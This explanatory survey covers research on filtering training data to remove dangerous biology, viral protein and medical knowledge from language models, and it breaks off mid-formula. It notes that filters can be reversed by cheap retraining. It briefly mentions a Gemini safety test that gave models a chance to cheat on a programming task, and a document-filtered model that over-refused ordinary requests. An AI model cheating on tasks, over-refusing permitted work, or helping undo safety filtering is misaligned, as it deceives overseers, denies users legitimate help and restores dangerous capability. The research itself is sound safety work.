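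The results at other thresholds add some evidence against a serious loss, which would probably have appeared at several of them. But they all rely on the same questions, so they don't remove the uncertainty that comes from the choice of questions.

Training adds its own noise, so two models trained on equally good data will still differ a little. *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024) recommends crediting a change in the data only when its effect exceeds the variation between runs that are identical except for their random starting point. According to *Signal and Noise* (2025), repeating runs this way is too expensive for large models.

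*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) gives a rough estimate of this noise. One partly trained model went through the last 10% of training three times, on different data each time. The MMLU scores were 36.1%, 36.2% and 36.3%, but scores on a smaller test of school science ranged from 73.8% to 75.1%. Fully separate runs would probably differ more.

Researchers could detect smaller losses by asking more questions on the most exposed subjects or by measuring perplexity on biology and chemistry textbooks. Perplexity helps because every token in a textbook provides some evidence, while a multiple-choice question provides only one right or wrong answer.

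## Filtering dangerous biology: Deep Ignorance and viral proteins

Chen and colleagues didn't publish how much text or what kinds of documents their filter removed. O'Brien and colleagues published both for a filter aimed only at biology, and released the trained models so that others could examine them. They were mainly concerned with *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and alter. A company can screen requests to a model on its own servers, but not those that someone types into a downloaded copy, so the knowledge stored in an open-weight model matters more.

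### From a word list to a trained model

The word list came from 15,231 scientific papers that experts had placed inside the target. A large language model, Llama 3.3 70B, extracted the technical terms from each paper, then removed those it classified as irrelevant to biological risk. The researchers kept a term only if at least 40% of its occurrences in the expert-sorted papers were in papers inside the target. This left 6,178 terms. Many are names of viruses or laboratory materials that rarely appear outside research papers, but others, such as "bioinformatics" and "immune complexes", are common in much of biology.

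The list sent 8.42% of documents in the main part of pretraining and 9.36% in the final part to the second stage, the classifier trained on 198,184 labeled documents. The classifier scores long documents in chunks.

Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion came from web pages, and the last 50 billion mixed web pages with scientific papers, encyclopedia articles and practice questions. The researchers included more science than usual in the last 50 billion so that the unfiltered model would learn enough biology for a filter to make a visible difference.

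They compared two main filters. The *strong filter* used only the word list and removed every document it flagged, about 35 million of the 410 million in the main part. The *weak filter* did the same for the first 500 billion tokens, which were most of training, and added the classifier only in the final part. There it removed 4.96% of documents, compared with 9.36% for the strong filter.

O'Brien and colleagues leaned toward removing too much at nearly every step. In their prompt for labeling web pages, they instructed the model to count borderline texts as part of the target and to lean the same way on technical text about COVID-19. They removed a document of any length if even one chunk scored above 0.0105.

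It is hard to tell how much harmless text the filtering removed. The researchers published precision and recall only for the word list, on labeled test documents. They did not measure either filter's accuracy on the real training data, because labeling enough of it would have been too difficult. They reasonably infer from the filtered models' low test scores that recall was high enough, but those scores don't measure precision.

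Another Deep Ignorance model gives a rough idea of the word list's precision. This model used both filter stages throughout, with the classifier's threshold at 0.5, and the filter removed only 0.94% of the documents in the main part of pretraining. The classifier therefore gave almost nine in ten of the flagged documents a score below 0.5. If those scores were roughly right, the word list's precision on web pages was about 11%, far below the 44% and 58% on the test sets, and the strong filter removed about 31 million harmless documents.

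### What the filters removed

Most of the documents removed from the final part of training were scientific papers, often on medicine, public health or virology. O'Brien and colleagues printed two randomly chosen examples from each of six sources. The weak filter removed all 12, so the word list and then the classifier had flagged each one.

Seven of the 12 concern biology or medicine. They include a study of hepatitis B patients, a report on lung transplants in mice, and an encyclopedia entry on combining antibiotics. An eighth is a popular article about deadly viruses. The other four have almost nothing to do with biology: a news report on oil prices during the Omicron wave, an entry on a college basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short, a question about protecting software from reverse engineering, and a French translation exercise that mentions drought monitoring.

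None of the 12 explains how to make anything dangerous, although some of the medical papers may still be documents the filter was meant to catch, which include harmless research close to the dangerous kind. The sample can't be used to estimate precision because it weights small and large sources equally, but it does show some causes of the errors. Documents that mention the pandemic in passing are common false positives, much like the long pages that C4's word list removed for a single word. The classifier may have misclassified the translation exercise because it was trained only on English text. The researchers think their filters' false positive rates are probably high.

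### Removing the shortcuts from the benchmark

O'Brien and colleagues measured dangerous knowledge with the biology questions in WMDP, the benchmark Chen and colleagues also used. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on these questions, so O'Brien's team fixed the test in two ways.

The researchers first showed three capable models the four possible answers to each question without the question itself. Guessing would score 25%, but the models scored between 50% and 55%. All three chose correctly on 405 of the 1,273 questions, while three independent guessers would all have been right on about 20. The researchers set these questions aside and kept the other 868.

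They also made a version in which the model never sees the answers side by side. A program adds each answer to the question separately and records the probability the model gives that answer, adjusted for length because longer answers are otherwise less probable. The answer with the highest adjusted probability counts as the model's choice. This doesn't work for questions with options such as "all of the above", so the researchers dropped 197 questions and kept 1,076.

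The table gives the results for every combination of filters, with MMLU for comparison. Guessing scores 25% on all three tests:

| Filter in the main part | Filter in the final part | WMDP biology, answers shown | WMDP biology, answers hidden | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Word list | Word list | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Word list | Two stages | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |
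| Two stages | Two stages | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% |
| Two stages | Word list | 36.8% | 25.2% | 43.2% |

The filtered models lost 35% to 50% of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing when the answers were shown, and at least 84% when they were hidden. The differences among the four filters could be due to chance, since each WMDP score has a standard error of one to two percentage points. The classifier therefore made no clear difference to how much dangerous biology the models learned.

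However, the 405 discarded questions did not test guessing alone. The unfiltered model answered 73% of them correctly and the strongly filtered model 49%, a drop of 24 points, compared with 9 points on the remaining questions. If the shortcuts had required no biology, the two models should have used them about equally well. Some familiarity with the subject apparently helps a model tell which answer sounds true. By discarding these questions, the researchers may have removed some tests of real knowledge along with the shortcuts.

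Another experiment in Deep Ignorance supports the same conclusion. The researchers had a language model rewrite biology papers to make the facts wrong, then added the rewritten papers to the filtered training data. They hoped that false beliefs would protect the trained model better than ignorance, but its scores on the dangerous questions often rose. They suspect that the rewritten papers made the model more familiar with biological concepts, and so better at exploiting clues in the answers.

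A filter might also lower scores by removing practice exams, so that the model learns the facts but not the exam format. To check this, the researchers trained the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one on almost 99,000 multiple-choice documents. Both improved by about two points and the gap between them stayed at about ten, so a lack of practice with the format probably did not cause the gap.

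### Which biology the tests covered

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether filtering also weakened legitimate capabilities. They found only minor effects on MMLU scores, both in school and college biology and in 53 subjects outside biology. They also tested everyday physical reasoning and passage completion, and found no overall decline.

Using the word list throughout lowered the overall MMLU score by 1.7 points, about 9% of the model's advantage over guessing. Using both stages in the final part reduced the loss to 0.1 points. But in a separate comparison of the same two models, the gap was one point, so differences of this size are weak evidence. The school and college biology tests also have fewer questions than the biology and chemistry set that Chen and colleagues used, and even that set could have missed a five-point drop.

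The biology scores reflect the choice of replacement documents as well as the filter. When the researchers removed documents from the final part of training, they replaced them with documents that the word list had flagged but the classifier had approved, which kept the amount of science about the same. A developer who used general web pages as replacements might see a larger drop in biology scores.

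Virology and medical genetics belong to neither group, because their questions overlap with WMDP's. It makes sense to leave them out of the retain domain, because a filter against dangerous virology is supposed to lower the virology score, and counting that drop as damage would penalize the filter for working. But with both subjects left out of the results altogether, nobody can see how much ordinary virology the model lost. A doctor treating hepatitis and a researcher designing a vaccine both need some of the knowledge in the papers that the filter removed. O'Brien and colleagues' tests would have missed a collapse in virology like the one that unlearning caused in Li and colleagues' experiment.

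Averaging over the 53 subjects could hide a smaller loss, because the group still includes several medical subjects, such as anatomy and clinical knowledge, alongside law, history and philosophy. It would help to report the medical subjects separately, and to have experts distinguish the virology questions that overlap with the target from those any doctor should be able to answer.

The models remained ignorant through retraining on about 300 million tokens of biology papers, more than ten times the amount that safeguards added after training had withstood. However, they could still use dangerous information in the prompt, and they answered well when given a passage that contained the answer.

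### Whether larger models would need a broader filter

The unfiltered model in this study had learned less than other open models of similar size. It answered 53% of WMDP's original biology questions correctly, while Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, answered 72%. A more capable model might infer some of the removed information from related facts left in its training data. To prevent that, a developer might have to remove much more biology.

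Anthropic has become more doubtful about filtering since the experiment by Chen and colleagues, and now calls it "a blunt instrument", partly because it produces one model with one fixed set of capabilities. Its staff who work on preventing misuse found that removing only text directly about chemical and biological weapons had a fairly small effect. Broader filters gave mixed results. The staff thought an effective filter would probably have to remove so much biology and chemistry that the model would be much less useful to scientists. They also expected filtering to matter less as models do more of their own research with search tools.

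O'Brien replied that Anthropic hadn't released enough detail for others to judge this. It had not said how much ordinary biology knowledge was lost for a given reduction in dangerous knowledge, or whether it filtered with a simple word list or in several stages. It also had not said whether it replaced the removed documents with harmless biology, which in O'Brien's experience prevented most of the damage. O'Brien also suggested that a company could train two versions of a model. Most people would use the filtered one, and registered biologists would use a version trained further on the removed material.

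The two positions are partly compatible. O'Brien's results show that a crude filter can remove a lot of dangerous knowledge from a small model with little measured loss of other capabilities, while Anthropic is concerned with much larger models. There is little public evidence on those. O'Brien and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that the companies that reported filtering for safety had not described their methods, the amount they removed, or the effect on the model. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, a series of brief posts, O'Brien worries that companies treat filtering as a robust solution, and says that aggressive filtering "won't hold up as model capabilities improve".

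### Viral proteins, a target with a clear boundary

Much of the trouble with these filters is that no sharp line separates dangerous biology from medicine, and a web page can mention a virus for many reasons. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) studied a case where the line is much clearer.

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters. A protein language model learns from millions of these strings by predicting hidden letters. Researchers use such models to predict, for example, a protein's shape or how a mutation will affect it. The same abilities could help someone design a more harmful virus, and developers of two well-known biological models have left many viral sequences out of their training data.

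Maiwald and colleagues didn't need a word list or a classifier. Each of the nearly 50 million sequences in their dataset has a label for the organism it comes from, and a public taxonomy shows which organisms are viruses. They used these labels, with records of which hosts each virus infects, to define a series of filters:

| What the filter removed | Sequences removed | Share of the dataset |
|---|---|---|
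| Proteins from virus families that infect humans | 55,929 | 0.11% |
| Proteins from virus families that infect humans, animals, plants or fungi | 130,503 | 0.26% |
| Proteins from all viruses | 434,907 | 0.88% |
| Proteins from all viruses, and any similar proteins | 2,363,337 | 4.77% |

The last filter also removed proteins from other organisms if at least 30% of their letters matched a viral protein over most of its length. The researchers trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, and compared their loss on held-out proteins with that of unfiltered models. They measured loss in *nats*, a unit based on natural logarithms. If the loss rises by *x* nats, the probability that the model gives to the correct amino acid typically falls by a factor of

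*e*^(−*x*)

The next table shows the effect of removing all viral proteins:

| Model size (parameters) | Increase in loss on viral proteins | Fall in probability of the correct amino acid |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.006 nats | 1% |
| 35 million | 0.019 nats | 2% |
| 150 million | 0.074 nats | 7% |
| 650 million | 0.125 nats | 12% |
| 3 billion | 0.173 nats | 16% |

On non-viral proteins, the filtered model's loss stayed within 0.008 nats of the unfiltered model's at every size, a difference of less than 1% in probability. The gap on viral proteins widened with size because larger unfiltered models learned more about viruses, while the filtered ones had little viral data to learn from. In a test of mutations, the correlation between predicted and measured effects in viral proteins rose by 0.196 from the smallest to the largest model without the filter, but by only 0.071 with it. For non-viral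 proteins, the correlation rose by about 0.23 with or without the filter.

The increases in loss behind these averages varied widely between viruses. In the largest model, about 78% of the increase came from one family, the retroviruses, which includes HIV. The unfiltered model predicted retroviral proteins much better than those of any other family, so filtering could remove more capability there. In the 650-million-parameter model, filtering the training data raised the loss on influenza A by only 0.008 nats. On the other viruses on government lists of dangerous pathogens, the loss rose by 0.070 nats, compared with 0.361 for the remaining viruses that infect humans. A developer who looked only at the average would overestimate how much filtering had reduced the model's ability to predict proteins from the listed pathogens.

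Results on the mutation test were just as uneven. In the largest model, the average correlation for viral proteins fell by 0.124, but the researchers could be confident of a drop only for retroviruses. The six retroviral experiments account for slightly more than half of the total decline across all 31 experiments. The correlation for the family that includes influenza hardly changed.

A clear boundary removes several of the problems that O'Brien and colleagues faced. Coders don't have to agree on what a document means, because a database entry determines which category it belongs to. If the labels are right, recall and precision are almost perfect, and the labels needed only a few corrections by hand, such as adding three hantaviruses whose records didn't list a human host. The researchers could therefore study what the model learns from a category without wondering how much of it their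 filter had missed. They found that removing some viral families mostly affected those families and had little effect on other viruses.

The boundary is less clear once the filter also removes similar proteins, because it then depends on the 30% similarity cutoff. About 1.9 million of the 2.4 million sequences that the broadest filter removed don't come from viruses, so its precision is only 18% if the target is viral proteins. Yet this filter had the largest effect on viral proteins, with no visible loss of performance elsewhere. Low precision also did little measurable damage in the experiments of O'Brien and colleagues.

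The test for damage could also miss harm to performance on non-viral proteins that resemble viral ones. If the non-viral test set of 3,000 sampled proteins was representative, only about 120 were close enough to a viral protein for the broadest filter to have removed proteins like them from the training data. A 0.1-nat rise in loss on those 120 would have raised the average by only 0.004 nats. A separate score for such proteins would show whether the filter harmed performance on them.

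A clearly defined category can still be the wrong one to filter. Many viruses infect only bacteria, and most viral proteins are not dangerous in themselves. Maiwald and colleagues acknowledge that they measured skill with viral proteins rather than the ability to cause harm, and that no existing test connects the two for models of this kind. They also trained only one model of each type and stopped well before the usual length of training. The filter's effect was still growing when they stopped, so it might be larger in a fully trained model.

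The filter was much easier to undo than to build. Further training on the removed sequences restored almost all of the lost performance, using less than $80 of computation even for the largest model. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing O'Brien and colleagues' filter would also cost less than $100 for someone who already had suitable documents. O'Brien and colleagues expect getting those documents to be the main obstacle, since the WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to produce. That obstacle is much smaller for proteins because most of the relevant sequences are already in public databases.

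## Filtering single tokens instead of whole documents: the medical experiment

O'Brien and colleagues deleted a whole document, whatever its length, if any chunk scored above their threshold. Rathi and Radford tried deleting only the offending words. They wanted to minimize the model's medical knowledge without reducing its knowledge of biology.

### Why a document is a coarse unit

A 1,000-token article about traveling in Kenya may contain one 30-token sentence on malaria pills. A filter that works on whole documents must either delete the 970 harmless tokens or leave the 30 medical ones in the data. Such mixtures are common in FineWeb-Edu, the collection of web pages selected for educational value that Rathi and Radford trained on. By their classifier's count, only about 23% of its documents had no medical tokens, and in 37% more than a tenth of the tokens were medical. Their document classifier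 flagged 18% of the documents, and about half the tokens in those weren't medical.

A model can learn from the stray sentences, as GPT-2 did from scraps of French. To catch them all, a document filter would need a threshold so low that the filter would delete much of the dataset.

### Masking and removal

The training program measures the model's error in predicting each token and adjusts the parameters to reduce it. Rathi and Radford tried two ways of keeping medical tokens out of this process.

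*Loss masking* keeps the token in the text but ignores the model's error in predicting it. In the sentence "The nurse gave him amoxicillin and he slept until noon", the model isn't trained to predict "amoxicillin", but it still uses the word as context when it predicts "and he slept until noon". *Removal* also ignores the error, and it replaces every removed token with the same placeholder, so the model can't use the word as context either.

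Masking keeps the surrounding text coherent, which should help the model learn harmless subjects. But the model may still learn something about amoxicillin from the words that tend to follow it. Removing the tokens prevents this but leaves gaps in the text.

### Labeling tokens with another model's features

Labeling every word of thousands of documents by hand would take far too long. Rathi and Radford used the activations of an existing model instead, Google's Gemma 2 9B. A *sparse autoencoder* is a program that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few *features* from a large set, here about 16,000. Many features respond to a recognizable theme, such as drug research. The labeling had four steps:

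1. A language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, wrote a short description of what each feature responds to.
2. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, picked out the descriptions that concerned medicine. The researchers dropped features whose descriptions fit them poorly, which left 600.
3. They labeled a token medical if at least two of the 600 features responded to it very strongly, at least four standard deviations above the average.
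4. They extended the label to any neighboring token on which at least one medical feature was active at all, and repeated this until the labels stopped changing.

They required two features because a broad one, such as "references to health and medical information", also responds to ordinary biochemistry. The last step catches whole phrases such as "insert the catheter", where only "catheter" is obviously medical but all three words form the instruction.

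The labels still contain errors, and the researchers chose the cutoffs mostly by looking at the results. Gemma also processes text only from left to right, so its features at the word "virus" can't reflect anything later in the sentence. Running Gemma over the whole dataset would have taken too much computation, so the researchers used it to label a sample and trained a much smaller classifier on 8.2 million of the labeled tokens, half of them medical.

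### Reading the words on both sides

A token classifier faces the problem of word senses at every step, and the word that settles the sense of "virus" may come after it. Rathi and Radford therefore trained pairs of small language models, one reading forward and the other backward. For each token they joined the activations of the two models and fitted a probe to them. They compared these pairs with more conventional models that read both sides at once:

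| Model under the probe | F1 on web pages |
|---|---|
| ModernBERT-large, a general model with 395 million parameters | 0.812 |
| Conventional model with 65 million parameters, trained on FineWeb-Edu | 0.834 |
| Forward and backward pair, 61 million parameters each | 0.880 |
| Forward and backward pair, 113 million each | 0.885 |
| Forward and backward pair, 224 million each | 0.894 |

All five read the words on both sides, so the scores don't show how much reading in the second direction adds. They do suggest that a small model trained on suitable text can beat a larger general one, which matters for a program that has to read the entire dataset.

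### A lower F1 and a better filter

For comparison, the researchers trained a document classifier on the same pair of 224-million-parameter models. It reached an F1 of 0.941, higher than the token classifier's 0.894, but the two scores measure different tasks. The document score is based on Claude Sonnet 4's labels for whole documents, while the token score is based on labels for individual tokens from Gemma's features.

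A document classifier that matched its labels perfectly would still delete every harmless word in a medical document. About half of the tokens in the flagged documents weren't medical, so counted by tokens, precision was about 50%. Even if those documents had contained every medical token in the dataset, the F1 counted by tokens could not have exceeded

2 × 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 + 1) ≈ 0.67

The token classifier's score of 0.894 may also be too high for real data, if medical tokens made up half of the test sample as they did in the training sample.

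To compare the filters, Rathi and Radford trained 521-million-parameter models on data from which each classifier had removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens, then measured loss on medical papers and on biology papers. Whenever the token filter and the document filter raised medical loss equally, the token filter raised biology loss less.

F1 was a better guide to filter quality when comparing filters of the same kind. When Rathi and Radford adjusted each of their token classifiers to remove exactly 20% of tokens, the more accurate ones generally made better filters. Chen and colleagues had found the opposite with their prompted classifier, but they had tested it on synthetic documents, whereas Rathi and Radford's test pages came from the dataset they were filtering.

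### How much medicine the models lost

Differences in loss are hard to interpret, so Rathi and Radford converted them into computation. They took the filtered model's loss on medical text and estimated how much computation an unfiltered model would need to predict that text equally badly:

slowdown = computation used by the filtered model / computation an unfiltered model needs for the same loss

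For the largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown on medicine with token removal was over 7,000, meaning that the model had used over 7,000 times as much computation as its level of medical knowledge required. With document filtering, the slowdown was about 30.

The figure of 7,000 is less certain than the figure of 30 because it depends on extending a fitted line past the last measured point. The researchers gave larger models proportionally more text, so computation grew roughly with the square of model size. Their smallest model, with 61 million parameters, would have needed about a 900th of the computation of the largest. A slowdown of 7,000 therefore corresponds to an unfiltered model smaller than any in the series. The gap between the two filters is too large for this uncertainty to reverse their order.

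When the researchers left the first 40% of training unfiltered, the filter became about ten times less effective, so a developer can't save much by filtering only the end of pretraining.

Masking acts directly on the loss, so loss may exaggerate its effect. The researchers therefore also tested the largest models with questions. All the filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. On written answers to common health questions, Claude Sonnet 4 judged the token-filtered models correct at most a tenth as often as the unfiltered one. When asked how adults get botulism, the model trained with masking gave bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, the filtered models answered as if "cold" meant low temperature.

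Scores on MMLU's biology questions fell slightly with token filtering, while those on other sciences and the humanities didn't noticeably change. This is good evidence against a large drop in biology ability, but MMLU has too few biology questions to detect a modest one. The researchers also measured loss on biology papers, but they used their token labels to strip the test texts of words from the wrong subject. This loss measurement therefore probably leaves out some of the vocabulary that biology shares with medicine, where most of the damage would be.

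Retraining also restored medical knowledge more slowly in the filtered models than in a model that had gone through unlearning. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned the 1.8-billion-parameter models on medical papers until each matched the unfiltered one. The document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as many tokens as the unlearned model, the one trained with masking needed 3 times as many, and the one trained with removal needed 13 times as many.

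### Filtering and the size of the model

Both kinds of filter had a larger effect on larger models. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) found the same with a different dataset in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. They trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, with and without a rare programming language and papers on cybersecurity and nuclear physics. As size increased, the filtered models fell further behind the unfiltered ones on the missing subjects but kept up on everything else. Maiwald and colleagues saw the same pattern with viral proteins.

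Roland and colleagues suspect that a small model improves on any subject mainly by learning how language works in general, which it can do from other text. A larger model has already learned that, so more of its further improvement comes from learning the subject itself, which a filter can prevent.

Rathi and Radford warn that this trend could reverse if a very capable model can learn a dangerous skill from the few examples a filter misses. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), a study of filters that remove low-quality text, found that large models with enough training can learn useful information even from very noisy data. The same ability could help a model learn biology when a filter removes too much of it, or learn medicine from the text a filter misses. These experiments therefore don't resolve Anthropic's doubts about much larger models.

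### Bad labels

To find out how much mistakes matter, Rathi and Radford took the output of their best token classifier and flipped a random share of its decisions. That classifier was right about 89% of the time, measured against the labels from Gemma's features. With accuracy *a* and a flip rate *r*, the new error rate is

error = 1 − *a*(1 − *r*) − *r*(1 − *a*)

Flipping 5% of the classifier's decisions raises its error rate from 11% to about 15%. The filter's effectiveness fell steeply with the first added errors and more slowly after that. A small drop in accuracy therefore weakens the filter most when the classifier is good to begin with.

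Random flips let through a small sample of every medical topic. A real classifier is more likely to miss one topic almost entirely, such as a new disease whose name was not in its training data. Even if the average error rate were the same, the model would learn that topic almost as if there were no filter.

One remedy is to lower the threshold and accept poorer precision. An aggressive filter removes nearly all the medical text and a lot of harmless text, but a large model can still learn other subjects if enough harmless text remains. Among models of up to 521 million parameters, more aggressive filters came closer to the best combination of weak medical ability and strong general ability as model size increased. They also made models of any given size worse at everything, so the developer would have to train a larger model to make up the loss.

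Rathi and Radford conclude that a bad classifier can make a good filter if the developer has enough computation, but they varied the threshold of their best classifier, not of a bad one. A bad classifier gives some medical tokens very low scores, and lowering the threshold far enough to catch those tokens might remove most of the dataset.

The classifier can be trained on crude labels. In one experiment, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4 label whole documents, then gave every token its document's label. This mislabels millions of ordinary words, yet the resulting classifiers were only slightly worse at finding medical tokens and somewhat worse at filtering training data for larger models. The mistakes probably cancel out, because a word like "Tuesday" appears in both medical and nonmedical documents and the classifier learns nothing from it, while "catheter" appears almost entirely in medical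 ones.

In another experiment, a weak classifier built on a 13-million-parameter model labeled the training data for a much stronger one. The strong classifier was more accurate than the weak one when trained to classify tokens, but less accurate when trained to classify whole documents.

So weak labels can be good enough to train a token classifier when their errors are scattered, as they probably were here, but not when the codebook leaves out a whole branch of medicine.

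Token filtering may also work without subject labels for individual tokens. *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) scores each token by comparing the losses of two models, one fitted to harmful examples and one to useful ones, much as Chen and colleagues did for documents with their canary model. This method still requires someone to supply both sets of examples.

### Confining a capability instead of filtering it

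In ordinary training, any example can adjust any of the model's parameters. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) proposed reserving some parameters for the forget domain. During training, an example with the forget label adjusts mainly these parameters. The developer then deletes the reserved parameters, which ideally removes the capability.

The method's main attraction is its claimed tolerance for examples that the labeling missed. Once the reserved parameters have specialized in, say, virology, they also help predict unlabeled virology text, so the rest of the model has less error to correct and learns less from that text. Cloud and colleagues call this *absorption*. In one demonstration, they routed only the word "California" to a single reserved position in the model's activations, and that position also came to represent Oregon, Texas and Sacramento.

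They compared gradient routing with filtering on children's stories, trying to make the model forget any story that mentioned trees or forests. When some of those stories had no label, gradient routing removed more than filtering did. But it also made the model worse at the other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of text they routed.

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) refined the method and measured how much the rest of the model learned from the missed examples. They trained a small model on English and Spanish stories and tried to remove its knowledge of Spanish. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabeled. After they deleted the reserved parameters, the model knew about as much Spanish as one trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabeled amount. A model trained on filtered data would have learned from all 144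 million. The share that leaked into the rest of the model fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

Two languages are easy to tell apart, however, and biology is much more entangled with its neighbors. For a harder test, Shilov and colleagues trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia and removed biology, using the topic labels from Wikipedia's own automatic classifier. A weak filter deleted only the biology articles. A strict one also deleted medicine, chemistry and the environment. The table gives the share of the unfiltered model's training computation that each method in effect wasted, judged by the final loss:

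| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Gradient routing | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The negative numbers mean that the filtered models did better than the unfiltered one, because the freed training time went to additional general articles. Gradient routing left the model knowing about as much biology as a model trained with a hundredth of the computation, compared with about a twentieth for the weak filter. But it also reduced performance in medicine and chemistry far more. Shilov and colleagues prefer to compare models at points in training where they predict the neighboring subjects equally well. By that comparison, gradient routing removed more biology than either filter. Which comparison matters depends on whether the developer has enough computation for the extra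 training.

The Spanish experiment also varied the classifier's recall and false positive rate across their full ranges. Gradient routing generally removed more Spanish than filtering did unless recall was perfect, but filtering generally preserved more English.

Roland and colleagues gave each of four subjects, including virology, its own small removable module in an 800-million-parameter model. When every document was labeled, removing a module had about the same effect as filtering. When only half of the documents were labeled, the model without the module was as good at the removed subjects as an unfiltered model 60% of the way through training, while a filtered model was as good as one 85% of the way through. Removing the module still left a lot of knowledge, perhaps because the general web text in every model's training data also discussed viruses and computer security.

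A developer who trains with modules can also use a single run to produce the two versions that O'Brien suggested, by removing the virology module for everyone except registered biologists. Filtering would require a separate run for each version.

The evidence for absorption is fairly consistent, but all three studies share an author, Alex Cloud, and compared gradient routing with filters that delete whole documents. A token filter would catch many of the stray sentences that a document filter misses. It is an open question whether gradient routing would still have an advantage over a token filter with equally bad labels.

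### Refusing questions about the missing subject

A developer who removes dangerous knowledge from a model still wants it to refuse dangerous requests instead of making up answers. The toxicity experiments suggested that filtering could make this harder, because models trained on less toxic text were worse at recognizing toxicity. To check, Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their 1.8-billion-parameter models to refuse health questions and answer general requests normally, then tested them on new examples of both.

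The model trained with token removal refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of general requests. The model trained with masking refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered one. The document-filtered model refused general requests almost as often as health questions, so it had mostly learned to refuse regardless of topic. It did better when the researchers trained the models to produce a single refusal marker instead of a sentence, which suggests the form of the refusal was part of its problem.

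Rathi and Radford think the result was good because a model only has to separate familiar words from unfamiliar ones to refuse medical questions. Recognizing an insult is harder, because the words are familiar and only their use is toxic. Tests of small models trained with token filtering support this explanation. The models could tell medical text from other text, but were much worse than an unfiltered model at telling neurology from infectious disease. A developer could therefore teach such a model to refuse all medical questions, but would have trouble teaching it to refuse questions about one branch of medicine and answer questions about another.

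The explanation doesn't account for the document-filtered model. It was trained on less medical text than the unfiltered model, so medical words should have been easier for it to pick out, yet it confused the two kinds of request more. The researchers repeated the refusal training three times for each model, but apparently not the pretraining, so some of the difference may be specific to that one model.

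### Medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge

Rathi and Radford chose medicine because models of this size learn too little about weapons for filtering to have a measurable effect. Medicine is much easier to filter in some ways because it is common on the web, which makes labeled examples plentiful and the base rate high. An equally accurate classifier would have much lower precision on a rarer target.

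The medical filter also had the advantage of labels derived from Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemma 2 9B, which had far more medical knowledge than any model trained in the experiment. A company training its most advanced model has no better model to label the data, and a small model's features may not distinguish a dangerous laboratory technique from a routine one.

Rathi and Radford based their definition of medicine mostly on the topics in the exams they later used as tests. For example, they counted virology and neurology as medicine but excluded psychiatry, public health and pregnancy. This is reasonable for comparing filters, but it means the near-chance exam scores were achieved with a definition of medicine chosen to fit those exams. For a weapons filter, nobody has a complete list of the questions an attacker might ask.

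## Filtering behaviors out of fine-tuning data: OLMo and Gemini

Medical text is easy to recognize partly because of its vocabulary, but a chatbot's habits, such as presenting both sides of every argument, have no distinctive vocabulary and can appear in an answer on any subject. Many of these habits become noticeable only after fine-tuning, so a developer would naturally try to filter them out of the fine-tuning data.

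For Google's Gemini models, fine-tuning seems to be the stage that matters most for safety. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties* (2026) compares two Gemini models after fine-tuning alone with their released versions, which had also gone through later stages such as reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards. Each model's two versions behaved similarly on the safety tests, including one that gave them a chance to cheat on a programming task. The researchers don't extend this finding to other companies' models. One reader suggested that Gemini's reinforcement learning might simply have done little for safety.

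### A shortened fine-tuning of OLMo

In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (2026), Rosser and Lee tried to remove seven behaviors from OLMo 3 7B, an open model, by filtering its public training data. Josh Engels and Neel Nanda, who also ran the Gemini study described below, supervised the work.

Repeating OLMo's full fine-tuning for every filter would have taken too much compute, so the researchers used 25,000 examples, about 1% of the original set, with the same mix of subjects. They trained only a small set of added parameters and left the original ones unchanged. They started from the *mid-trained* model, which had been pretrained and then trained on another 100 billion tokens, mostly of math, code, instructions and worked reasoning.

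The resulting model gave a usable answer in the role of an assistant 49% of the time, compared with 14.5% for the mid-trained model and 98% for the officially fine-tuned one.

The researchers picked seven behaviors that were more common after fine-tuning. They wrote 100 questions and a scoring guide for each behavior, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 used the guide to score the answers. They then scored every training example for how much it seemed to contribute to the behavior, removed the top 10% or 25%, retrained from the same starting point, and asked the questions again. For comparison, they also retrained after removing the same number of examples at random, because training on less data can by itself weaken a behavior.

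### Finding the responsible examples

*Data attribution* estimates how much each training example contributed to something the model does. Rosser and Lee tried four kinds.

The simplest method used Gemini 3 Flash as a judge to score each example from −5 to 5 for how much it might encourage the behavior, even indirectly.

A probe does the same job from the model's activations. For each behavior, a larger OLMo model wrote answers that showed it strongly and answers that showed its opposite. The researchers found the direction *w* that best separated the two groups and scored each training example by

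*s*(*x*) = *w* · (*h*(*x*) − *μ*)

where *h*(*x*) is the example's average activation, *μ* is the average over all examples, and *w* has length 1. A high score means that the example lies far toward the behavior.

The activation-based method needs no written examples of the behavior. It starts from questions that bring the behavior out and measures how fine-tuning shifted the model's activations on them. A training example scores highly if fine-tuning shifted the model's activations on it in the same direction.

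Gradient-based methods try to estimate what would happen if an example counted for slightly more in training. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, give the usual formula:

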